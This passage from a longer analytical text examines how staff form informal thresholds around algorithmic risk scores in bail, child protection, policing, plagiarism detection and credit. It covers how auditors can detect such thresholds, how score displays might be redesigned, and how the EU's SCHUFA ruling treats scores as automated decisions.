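An official cutoff at the same score can cause the entire jump. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score from 1 to 6 for new arrests. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points between 5 and 6. The software recommended detention for everyone with a 6, which could explain the drop, but an auditor with only scores and decisions might report an informal threshold there. A label can also cause a jump without any recommendation, as it did at Kentucky's boundary between low and moderate risk. The auditor therefore needs old screenshots, training slides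 and settings as well as the current policy.

A scale with few values causes a different problem. The standard error of 3.3 points reflects chance variation in the 800 reports, but not uncertainty about the shape of the curve between 6 and 7, where there are no reports. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* likens a dataset with 429 distinct scores to one with 429 observations, however many people share each score. By that standard, the four scores in the invented table are like four observations.

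The auditor can deal with this by stating how quickly she thinks a smooth curve could bend. The steps on either side of the jump are 3 points each. If she assumes that, without a threshold, a step could be at most 5 points larger than the one before it, the middle step could have been as large as 8 points. That leaves at least 26 points of the 34-point jump unexplained, before allowing for sampling error. A colleague who allows an increase of 20 points instead of 5 would get only 11. More reports would not settle their disagreement, but finer scores would help, so the auditor should ask for the model's raw output as well as the displayed score.

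### Outcomes for investigated families only

So far the auditor has known which children were in danger, but in practice the office would find out mainly by investigating. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a detained defendant cannot miss court. In child welfare, outcomes are missing when staff don't intervene. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that researchers see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports that staff investigate.

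The next table divides the same 1,600 reports by decision. The auditor has the numbers in the middle two columns but not those in the last.

| Score | Investigated | In danger among those investigated | In danger among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 136 | 48 (35%) | 52 of 264 (20%) |
| 6 | 148 | 59 (40%) | 61 of 252 (24%) |
| 7 | 284 | 108 (38%) | 32 of 116 (28%) |
| 8 | 296 | 127 (43%) | 33 of 104 (32%) |

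Screeners in this office have some skill at picking out the more dangerous reports at every score, so the visible rates overstate the true risk. The visible rates also fall by 2 points between scores of 6 and 7, although the true risk rises. We would expect this fall if screeners accept weaker allegations once the score reaches 7. But its standard error is about 5 points, so a real auditor could not conclude anything from it.

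Without further assumptions, she can only bound the true risk. At a score of 6, the investigations found 59 children in danger, and the 252 reports that weren't investigated could include anywhere from none to 252 more. The risk is therefore between 15 and 78 percent. At 7 it is between 27 and 56 percent. These ranges are so wide that the risk could jump at 7, stay flat or fall. Angelova and colleagues calculated the same kind of bounds for bail judges and found that anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of them might do worse than the algorithm. The problem is harder when the decision-maker knows things that aren't in the records. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also reports only partial identification, meaning a range instead of a single estimate.

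One way around the problem is to use an outcome that the office can see whether or not it investigated, such as a new report about the same family. However, an investigation may change the chance of a new report.

A better method is available if the office assigns cases by chance. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants were assigned to judges by shift, which was nearly random. Some judges released almost everybody, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for all defendants. The researchers plotted the 62 judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7 percent if judges released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent among the defendants they did release. If the invented office assigns reports by chance and one screener investigates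 95 percent of those with a score of 6, her findings will be close to the true risk at that score.

### Five workers with five lines

Pooling screeners' records can hide their individual thresholds completely. Suppose five screeners, with thresholds of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, handle equal shares of the reports at every score. Each investigates 30 percent of reports below her threshold and 70 percent of those at or above it.

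| Score | Screeners at or above their line | Share the whole office investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 38% |
| 6 | 2 | 46% |
| 7 | 3 | 54% |
| 8 | 4 | 62% |
| 9 | 5 | 70% |

Each screener's curve jumps by 40 points, but the office's curve rises by a steady 8 points at each step. Card and colleagues mention the same effect in their data, where tipping points that vary within a city turn a sudden break into a steep slope. A large jump in pooled records, like the 34 points in the first example, therefore suggests that many screeners use the same threshold.

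The auditor can fix this by plotting each screener separately, but each plot then has less data. With 400 reports per score, each of the five screeners has 80, and the standard error of a 40-point jump is about 7 points. The auditor is also searching 45 steps, nine for each screener, so after correcting for multiple comparisons, only jumps of about 24 points or more would stand out.

Real offices often have fewer cases per person. In the data that Cheng and Chouldechova used, the 27 regular screeners in Allegheny handled an average of about 800 reports each, or 40 at each score from 1 to 20 if the scores were evenly spread. An auditor who checked all 19 steps between adjacent scores for each screener would only just detect a jump of 40 percentage points. We can therefore infer little about whether individual screeners had thresholds from the roughly straight line that Cheng and Chouldechova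 found for the county.

Pooling records over time can mislead in the same way, since a worker may use one threshold in a quiet month and another in a busy one. Outside pressure can also change how staff use a score while the rules stay the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and soon returned to normal afterward, while misconduct rates hardly changed.

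### Different lines for different drivers

Staff may also use different thresholds for different groups. If a score is displayed, the auditor can check this by plotting each group separately. But a police officer deciding whether to search a car usually has only a private estimate of the chance of finding drugs or weapons, which an auditor can't see. In that case, the auditor can use a *threshold test* to try to infer the officer's threshold from how often police search each group and how often the searches succeed.

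Comparing success rates alone can mislead about where a threshold is, because a success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. Officers search everyone above 10 percent, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of Black drivers 50 percent, which looks like a lower threshold for searching Black drivers even though the threshold is the same.

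Their model assumes that each stopped driver has some probability *p* of carrying contraband, and that the officer searches when *p* is at least *t*. For each group in each police department:

Search rate = share of drivers with *p* ≥ *t*

Success rate = average *p* among drivers with *p* ≥ *t*

Each group in each department has three unknowns, *t* and the two numbers that describe the spread of *p*, but only two observed rates. The model reduces the number of unknowns by treating the spread of *p* as a combination of one part for the group and one part for the department. With four groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

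Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Inferred line |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Search success rates for white and Black drivers differ by only 3 percentage points, but the inferred threshold for searching white drivers is about twice that for Black drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 against 13 percent), which would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test inferred thresholds of 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers instead.

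These thresholds are a model's estimates, and no one has seen officers apply them as rules. Simoiu and colleagues found that the gap between the groups persisted when they allowed for thresholds that varied randomly from stop to stop. Variation linked to race would be a more serious problem for the test. If officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then, the test could show a lower threshold for Black drivers even if officers treated everyone alike at any given hour. The method has since become common in research on policing, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) reports that researchers have used it on tens of millions of stops.

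The same threshold on a displayed score can correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. If a score of 7 means a 35 percent risk in one group and a 20 percent risk in another, a screener who investigates everyone scoring 7 or higher is applying a 35 percent risk threshold to the first group and a 20 percent threshold to the second.

### What a line at 7 costs

Once the auditor has found a line, she can compare it with the one that would minimize the expected cost. For a calibrated risk, that line depends only on the costs of the two errors:

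*t* = *C*_FP / ( *C*_FP + *C*_FN )

Here *C*_FP is the cost of a false positive, a needless investigation, and *C*_FN is the cost of a false negative, a child in danger whom nobody visits. If a false negative is four times as costly as a false positive, *t* is 0.20, so the office should investigate every report with any of the four scores in the table.

Leaving out a report with a risk of *p* costs *p* × *C*_FN on average, and investigating it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. The average loss from leaving out a report above the line is the difference:

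*p* × *C*_FN − (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP = ( *C*_FP + *C*_FN ) × ( *p* − *t* )

If a needless investigation counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss from leaving out a report with risk *p* is 5 × (*p* − 0.20). This is 0.25 units for a report with a score of 5 and a risk of 25 percent, and 0.50 units for one with a score of 6 and a risk of 30 percent. A strict threshold of 7 would leave out 400 reports at each score, for a total loss of 100 + 200 = 300 units over 800 reports.

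The screeners in this invented example don't treat 7 as a strict cutoff. They investigate about a third of the reports that score below 7 and skip more than a quarter of those that score above it. The table compares four ways of handling the 1,600 reports.

| Policy | Investigations | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every report from 5 to 8 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Strict line at 7 | 800 | 300 |
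| Screeners' actual decisions | 864 | 154 |
| Same number at each score, chosen at random | 864 | 383 |

The screeners leave out 736 reports, of which 178 concern a child in danger. Missing those children adds 712 units of loss, while avoiding needless investigations saves 558, for a net loss of 154. This is about half the loss from a strict line, because the screeners use what they learn from the phone call. Without that skill, the same rates of investigation would be worse than a strict line. The loss from an informal threshold depends on how well staff choose among cases with the same score, and the auditor can estimate how well they choose only if she has solved the missing-outcome problem.

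The "minimum" also depends on the office having time for 1,600 investigations. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats capacity as a hard limit on any threshold, however low the cost formula would put it. If the office has time for only 800 investigations, a threshold of 7 is the best it can do with the score alone, and the 300 units are due to a staff shortage rather than a badly chosen threshold.

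The formula also assumes that an investigation always protects a child in danger. If it works only half the time, missing a case does half as much harm, and *t* rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 percent. A line at 7 would then be in exactly the right place. An auditor rarely knows how well investigations work because, as *Ground(less) Truth* explains, an agency sees what happens to each family only under the decision it made.

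She can avoid some of this uncertainty by working backward from the threshold. If investigations always work and there is no shortage of places, a threshold between 30 and 35 percent risk minimizes total harm only if missing a child is about 1.9 to 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation. Managers may never have discussed such a ratio, but they can say whether they agree with this one.

### When a line beats judgment

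Keeping to a threshold can be reasonable. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) describes threshold rules as "frequently optimal in well-behaved settings", and a shared threshold also treats like cases alike. Among the five screeners above, a family with a score of 6 has a 70 percent chance of an investigation if the report goes to one of two screeners and a 30 percent chance if it goes to one of the other three. A shared threshold would remove this dependence on who receives the report.

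Another argument is that many officials use their discretion badly. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020. Judges overrode the software's recommendation in 18 percent of them, including more than half of the cases where it recommended detention. A judge might override the software only because she prefers to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

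By this test, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points). On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random which defendants to release, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). The main result also appears in the abstract of the journal version by Angelova and colleagues.

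The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, so a court could not identify them by seniority. Past results were more useful, since a judge whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point worse than the algorithm's was about 0.7 points worse in her later cases. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

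The result may not apply to child protection. These judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A screener hears a new allegation that is not in the model's data. Allegheny's screeners often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, apparently with good reason. This supports letting screeners depart from the score, at least where they have good information of their own.

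Even in bail, the study doesn't justify an informal threshold. The algorithm in the study ranks defendants by a score that the researchers tested against outcomes, and it applies the same cut-off to everyone. To defend an informal threshold on the same grounds, someone would have to show that the score ranks families well, that colleagues use the same threshold, and that they move it when the model changes.

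Screeners in the invented office are inconsistent. They investigate 37 percent of reports scored 6 and don't investigate 29 percent of those scored 7, so a family can't predict from its score whether it will be investigated. Even if the screeners applied a strict threshold of 7, the managers would have to defend it by arguing that a missed child is only about twice as bad as a needless investigation, that investigations often fail to help, or that the office has no capacity for more.

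## Ways of showing scores that change how they are used

An agency that finds staff treating a score of 7 as an informal threshold can change what the screen shows, when staff see it, or what they must do when a case scores near 7. Experiments with such changes have had mixed results, and several plausible designs made no measurable difference to decisions.

### Fewer digits

A screen that shows "15%" instead of "15.3%" no longer suggests that the court can tell 15.3 from 15.1. Rounding makes a score slightly less accurate, and for a calibrated score the loss is easy to calculate. Statisticians often use the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 60 percent gets 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true risk is *q* and the screen shows *r*, the expected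 Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *r*)²

Rounding affects only the last term. If risks are spread evenly, rounding to steps of width *s* adds an average of *s*²/12. Steps of ten percentage points add about 0.0008, less than 1 percent of the 0.1275 that a 15 percent risk would score without rounding.

Rare outcomes are the exception, because low risks should be shown in finer steps than high ones. A 4 percent risk rounds to zero, which adds about 4 percent to its Brier score. More importantly, seeing "0%" for a child with a 1 in 25 chance of serious harm could lead a screener to close the report without reading further.

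Rounded numbers can also be ambiguous. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that "10%" may mean exactly 10 or roughly 10, and that "roughly" doesn't tell the reader how rough. He adds that rounding percentages to the nearest ten loses half the information. This is true in bits, since a choice among 100 values carries about 6.6 and a choice among 10 carries 3.3, but the Brier calculation shows that the lost half is worth much less than the half that remains. Lewis would keep the precise figure and state separately how firm it is. The extra digit is useful to an analyst who multiplies several estimates, because rounding errors build up, but less useful to a judge who reads one number before setting bail.

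### A range in place of a point

A range such as "10 to 20%" shows the uncertainty in a score. Some readers will ignore it and use the midpoint, and others may take a wide range as a sign that the system is bad. A range can also change who seems riskier. Suppose Ann's risk of missing court is 15%, with a range of 13 to 17%, and Ben's is 13%, with a range of 5 to 21%. An official who compares midpoints will worry more about Ann, while one who compares upper ends will worry more about Ben, whose range is wide only because few past defendants resemble him. If a tool's estimates are less certain for one ethnic group, officials who use the upper end will treat that group as riskier even when the best estimates are the same.

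Explaining the uncertainty in words may not help much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people in three groups. One group saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another saw an explanation of its verdict, and the third saw neither. The explanations had no measurable effect on participants' confidence in their own decisions, which averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, or on how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants did notice the AI's certainty, since they were slightly more confident when it was high (about 5.9 against 5.6).

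*Engaging with AI* (2025) had more encouraging results. Displaying confidence levels significantly improved people's reliance on the system, as they followed its correct suggestions more and its incorrect ones less. A version with detailed reasoning made little immediate difference. Neither study shows whether displaying a range would stop officials from using a cut-off, and officials could easily apply one to the midpoint or the upper end.

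### Bands, and what they throw away

Showing scores as bands also removes digits that imply false precision, but decisions can change abruptly at the boundaries between bands, as they did in Kentucky's courts. A color scale that shades gradually from green to red would have no boundaries, though staff could still treat a particular shade as a threshold.

Words can mislead even when they don't mark a boundary. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts the episode and measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when categories replace numbers.

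The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the probability scale into bands, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3 percent.

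| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| "Superforecasters" (top 2 percent each year) | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

A few questions inflate the averages for superforecasters, but even on the median question, grouping their forecasts into three bands made them 55 percent worse. This is a strong argument against showing only "low", "medium" and "high" when the underlying numbers are good.

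The argument against bands is much weaker when the numbers are poor. Untrained people working alone lost almost no accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into seven bands. For most forecasters, rounding their most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question, presumably because those forecasts were overconfident. A risk model that is overconfident at the top of its scale might also lose little accuracy if its highest scores were grouped into one band. Friedman and colleagues found that practice, an hour of training and teamwork were associated with more useful precision, while education and skill with numbers made little difference.

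The study also does not support showing scores with decimals. On the average question, rounding stopped making forecasts detectably worse once there were about six equal bands. The average superforecaster could use about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide.

The forecasts also came from people rather than software, and they mostly concerned events that resolved within months, whereas child welfare tools often predict two years ahead. Most importantly, the researchers rounded the forecasts afterward, so nobody had to make decisions using the bands. The study measures how much information the numbers contain, and a judge who misreads a precise number could still do worse than one who hears "moderate". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that people often defend vague estimates by arguing that precise ones could bias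 decision-makers, and that researchers have rarely tested this claim rigorously.

### Counts of similar cases

A court could replace "15%" with "30 of 200 similar defendants missed court". The count shows the judge that the figure describes a group, how many cases it is based on, and that 170 people came. It also guards against reading a rank or a similarity score as a probability, because nobody can fill in the sentence accurately without counting outcomes.

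However, showing a score as a frequency can be misleading. If a model calculates 15.3 percent from dozens of inputs and the screen shows "15 of 100 similar cases", there may be no such group of 100 cases. "Similar" can also mislead, because two families can have the same score for entirely different reasons. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County about possible changes to their screen, including a design that showed what had happened in the most similar past cases. Staff welcomed designs that helped them understand the tool, control it and give feedback, but expressed discomfort with judging one family by the history of others. Their objection has some force, since a screener's job is largely to find out what is different about this family, but the score itself is calculated from other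 families' histories even when the screen doesn't show this.

Showing the count as a picture may not change decisions either. Echeverry, in *A Balancing Act*, compared a gauge like Allegheny's with an *icon array*, a grid of small symbols where the colored ones represent people with the outcome. The 225 participants read one invented report and saw a risk of 57.5 out of 100 on a gauge or an icon array, with either a percentage or a text label. They then rated the case as low, medium or high risk. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average rating was 2.4 in three of the four groups and 2.3 in the other, so the format had no detectable effect.

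People who saw a percentage rated the tool as more useful (4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 or 3.9 for those who saw a label). Only this question, of several about the tool, showed a significant difference, so the result may be due to chance. The experiment is also weak evidence because it comes from a student's working paper, and Echeverry warns that respondents to the paid online survey may have misreported their backgrounds. Everyone saw the same score, so the results can't show whether a format makes people respond more strongly to a higher score.

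A screen that shows a rank should also show the actual rate. "Decile 10" sounds alarming, while "8 in 100 people in this group commit a violent offense" tells a judge how common the offense is. Adding the rate may not be enough, since Douglas County's child welfare staff ignored the percentage beside the score. A designer could make the rate the main figure and move the rank to a second page. The rate is more useful for deciding whether a case deserves any action, though a low rate can be falsely reassuring when the harm is severe. Staff still need a ranking to choose among cases when time or places are limited, as when a team has 50 places for 200 families.

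### The score after a first judgment

An official who sees the score first may let it influence how she reads the whole file. To prevent this, the software can prompt her to enter her own decision before it shows the score, and save both.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people each worked on up to 16 difficult visual puzzles. They answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise their answer again.

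| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants saw on screen that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would probably have done much better by copying it. Each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when the two disagreed. Committing to a view first may therefore lead people to keep wrong judgments as well as right ones. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. The explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

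Some software now makes it easier to see the scores before reading the work. Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism, also estimates how much of each essay an AI wrote. According to the University of Bristol's *New Turnitin AI writing score column in the Assignment Inbox* (2025), these estimates have appeared in a column beside the list of submissions since August 2025. A lecturer can therefore compare the whole class's scores before opening any of the essays. The column stays blurred until the lecturer accepts a disclaimer, but she only has to do this once, so it won't prompt her to think again about any particular student.

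### Turnitin's missing percentages

Turnitin is also an unusually well-documented example of a vendor hiding low scores. Its software scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and labels it "AI" if the score passes a threshold. The displayed percentage is the share of sentences with that label. A figure of 40 percent means that the software attributes two in five sentences to AI, not that there is a 40 percent chance the student cheated.

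Seven weeks after launching its AI-writing detector, Turnitin (2023) reported a test on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. False positives were more common among papers with scores below 20 percent, but K-12 Dive noted that the company did not disclose how common. Turnitin put an asterisk beside low scores to mark them as less reliable. It had considered hiding them, but teachers said this would take away information they could judge for themselves.

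In July 2024 Turnitin stopped showing scores from 1 to 19 percent in new reports. Its *2024 release notes* (2024) state that these reports show an asterisk instead, with no number and no highlighted sentences, "to avoid potential incidence of false positives". Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* says the change is meant to reduce misinterpretation. That seems more accurate, because the software can still mislabel a student's sentences even though the teacher no longer sees which ones.

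An essay with no suspected AI writing shows 0, so a teacher who sees an asterisk still knows that the software flagged something. She can't see which sentences it flagged and judge them for herself, so she may end up with a suspicion that neither she nor the student can test.

The minimum score for display can also look like a rule about conduct. A student or teacher at one community college asked what the threshold was for using AI in a paper. Shaffer (2024), in *What is the threshold for a student using AI*, answered that Turnitin uses 20 percent to avoid falsely identifying students. The answer is right about the software, but a reader could easily conclude that 19 percent is allowed and 21 percent is misconduct. Turnitin tells instructors not to treat the percentage as the sole basis for action. The exchange shows how one college explained the number, but it provides no evidence of what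 instructors there do at 20 percent.

Scores above 20 percent need care too. The company says that under 1 percent of fully human-written papers are wrongly flagged at this level. By May 2023, 9.6 percent of all submissions had scored above 20 percent. If the false positive rate were exactly 1 percent, and 91 of every 100 papers were written entirely by students, then nearly one in ten flagged papers would be written entirely by students. A teacher cannot work this out from seeing "35%" on the screen.

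A vendor could go further and show only the system's answer, without a score. In two of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, leaving out the AI's probabilities did not measurably reduce accuracy. In one, 100 people in five groups each solved ten visual puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Those without the AI got 24.6 percent right, and those with it got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did best, but not significantly better than the group that saw only its answer. In the other experiment, 80 people solved logic questions from a law school admission test. They got 48.5 percent right with the AI's answer alone and 47.0 percent with its probabilities. A written explanation from the AI raised accuracy to 72.5 percent.

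The groups had only 20 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from showing probabilities. These puzzles also can't measure what officials lose when numbers are withheld. An official who sees only "investigate" can't tell a 21 percent risk from a 90 percent one, and can't apply her own view of how bad each error would be.

### A published line

If decisions are going to change at some score anyway, an agency can choose that threshold openly and publish it with its reasons, including how much worse a missed case is than a needless intervention, how many cases staff can handle, and the error rates for different groups. A family or a defendant could then dispute those reasons, which they can't do when the threshold is only a caseworker's habit.

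An official threshold might improve on individual judgment. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 percent instead of 60.5 percent if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. They worked this out afterward from the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, and did not test the rule itself.

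Bucks County Community College's *Technology Guidelines for Academic Integrity* set a published threshold of 10 percent for text that matches other sources. Instructors don't have to accept an assignment at or above the threshold, but they may also ask for revisions, refuse the work or file charges at any percentage above zero. Students can therefore see where refusal becomes likely, but a score of 9 percent isn't guaranteed to be safe. The threshold may also encourage students to reword sentences until the score falls below 10 percent.

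For cases near the threshold, staff should record what besides the score decided the outcome. They should do this whether they follow the recommendation or depart from it, so that following it isn't the easier choice, as it may have been for Kentucky's judges. The form should also require a fact about the case, because a reviewer learns very little from a stock phrase such as "flight risk".

An agency then has to recheck the line whenever the model changes. Turnitin updated the design of its English model in October 2026, and it tests each release on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT to keep false positives under 1 percent. That protects honest students, but testing on those papers can't measure how much AI writing the new version misses. The University of Bristol warned staff in *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that an earlier update might give a final essay a different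 score from its draft, and that the company would not revise old reports. A lecturer who compared the two scores could mistake the update for a change in the student's behavior. Storing the model version with every score would prevent that mistake.

Someone outside the team should also audit the office's decisions for jumps, perhaps every three months. If the auditor finds a new jump that no policy explains, they should read the cases on either side of it and talk to the staff who decided them.

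### One screen, redesigned

A hypothetical child protection office receives a neighbor's report that two young children are often alone in the evening. The office's current screen opens with a red dial showing "17 out of 20: HIGH RISK". As in Douglas County, the score represents the risk of removal from home within two years. The office replaces the dial with the following elements, in this order.

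| Element | What the screener sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | "Would you investigate? Give your main reason." The score appears after she answers. | Records what she thought without the score |
| Rate | "Of 100 children with scores like this, about 15 left home within two years and about 85 did not." | Replaces a rank with something she can weigh |
| Evidence | "Based on 2,000 past children. The true figure is probably between 13 and 17." | Shows how firm the rate is |
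| Limits | "This figure uses past records only. It does not include today's call." | Tells her what she knows that the model doesn't |
| Official line | "We normally investigate at 20 in 100 or above, because we consider a missed child four times as bad as a needless visit." | Makes the rule and its reason open to challenge |
| Reason for the decision | "This case is within 5 points of the line. What fact decided it?" | Applies whether or not she investigates |
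| Model version | "Version 3, in use since March. Do not compare with earlier scores." | Prevents false comparisons after an update |
| Rank, on a second page | "Higher than about 80 percent of this year's reports." | Helps only when the team has to choose among cases |

The screen has no colors or risk labels. The screener has already written that she would investigate because the younger child is two and the neighbor has seen the stove on. The rate of 15 in 100 is below the official threshold, so policy doesn't require a visit, but the model has no data about the stove. She keeps her decision and enters the stove as the reason.

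The new screen may not work better, even though it contains more information. Screeners might type "concerned" in the first box to reach the score sooner, or learn to look only for the word "above" or "below" beside the official line. To test the screen, the office could give it to a random half of its teams, keep the dial for the rest, and compare the two groups' decisions at each score after six months.

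## When the law treats a score as the decision

The screener in the redesigned office signs her name to the decision about the two children. A bank clerk who refuses every loan below a certain credit score also signs his name, although the score has already determined the outcome. Whether a person or a score made the decision matters in law because some rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision, apply only to automated decisions. Courts in Europe and the United States have handled this problem quite differently.

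### A loan refusal in Germany

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how this right applies to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

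SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

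Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The requirement of automated processing was easy to meet, since software produced the score. Whether the score significantly affected the person depended on how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with too low a score "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

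This means SCHUFA makes the decision, so the clerk's signature at the bank no longer prevents Article 22 from applying. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would know how it calculated the score but would have no duty to give OQ the specific information about automated decisions. The bank might have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information.

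The GDPR prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must at least let the person contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Under the ruling, a company that sells scores would have to know how its clients use them to know its own legal duties. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everyone with that score, while the other mostly looks at salaries. The same calculation is an automated decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second.

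### Proving that a lender "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU took the phrase "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's findings and did not set a percentage. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* points out that it is unclear what "draws strongly" means in practice. A written policy of refusing everyone below 60 would be easy proof that a bank draws strongly on the score. If a bank has no such policy, its decision records could still reveal an informal threshold. The three invented banks below each have 200 applicants who scored just below 60 and 200 similar applicants who scored just above it.

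| Bank | Refused just below 60 | Refused just above 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 30% | 66 points |
| B | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| C | 96% | 95% | 1 point |

Bank A's records are strong evidence that a low score determines the outcome. The standard error of its gap is about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain it. Bank B's gap has a standard error of 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Even if this 6-point gap were real, it would show that the score has some influence, but hardly that it plays a "determining role", the CJEU's other phrase for the same idea.

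Bank C also refuses almost everyone just below 60, but the score may have little to do with it. The bank may lend only to people with high incomes, and few of its applicants may qualify. Or it may rely on the score, but with a cut-off of 75. A court that looked only at the refusal rate for low scores would treat Banks A and C alike.

OQ could not have produced a table like this, because the lender has the records. A data protection authority could, because the GDPR lets it demand the information it needs for its work.

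The CJEU also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorizes SCHUFA's scoring. Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act requires a scientifically recognized statistical method and forbids scores based only on addresses. The Wiesbaden court doubted that paragraph 31 was valid, partly because it regulates the use of a score but not its production. If it isn't valid and no other exception applies, SCHUFA's scoring breaches the prohibition in Article 22.

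It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when an agency calculates scores for its own staff. A child protection office that runs its own model has the formula and must explain its decisions, so the gap that worried the CJEU doesn't arise. A court might still find that the score plays a determining role, or it might treat the caseworker's signature as the decision and ask whether she contributed anything of her own.

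### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

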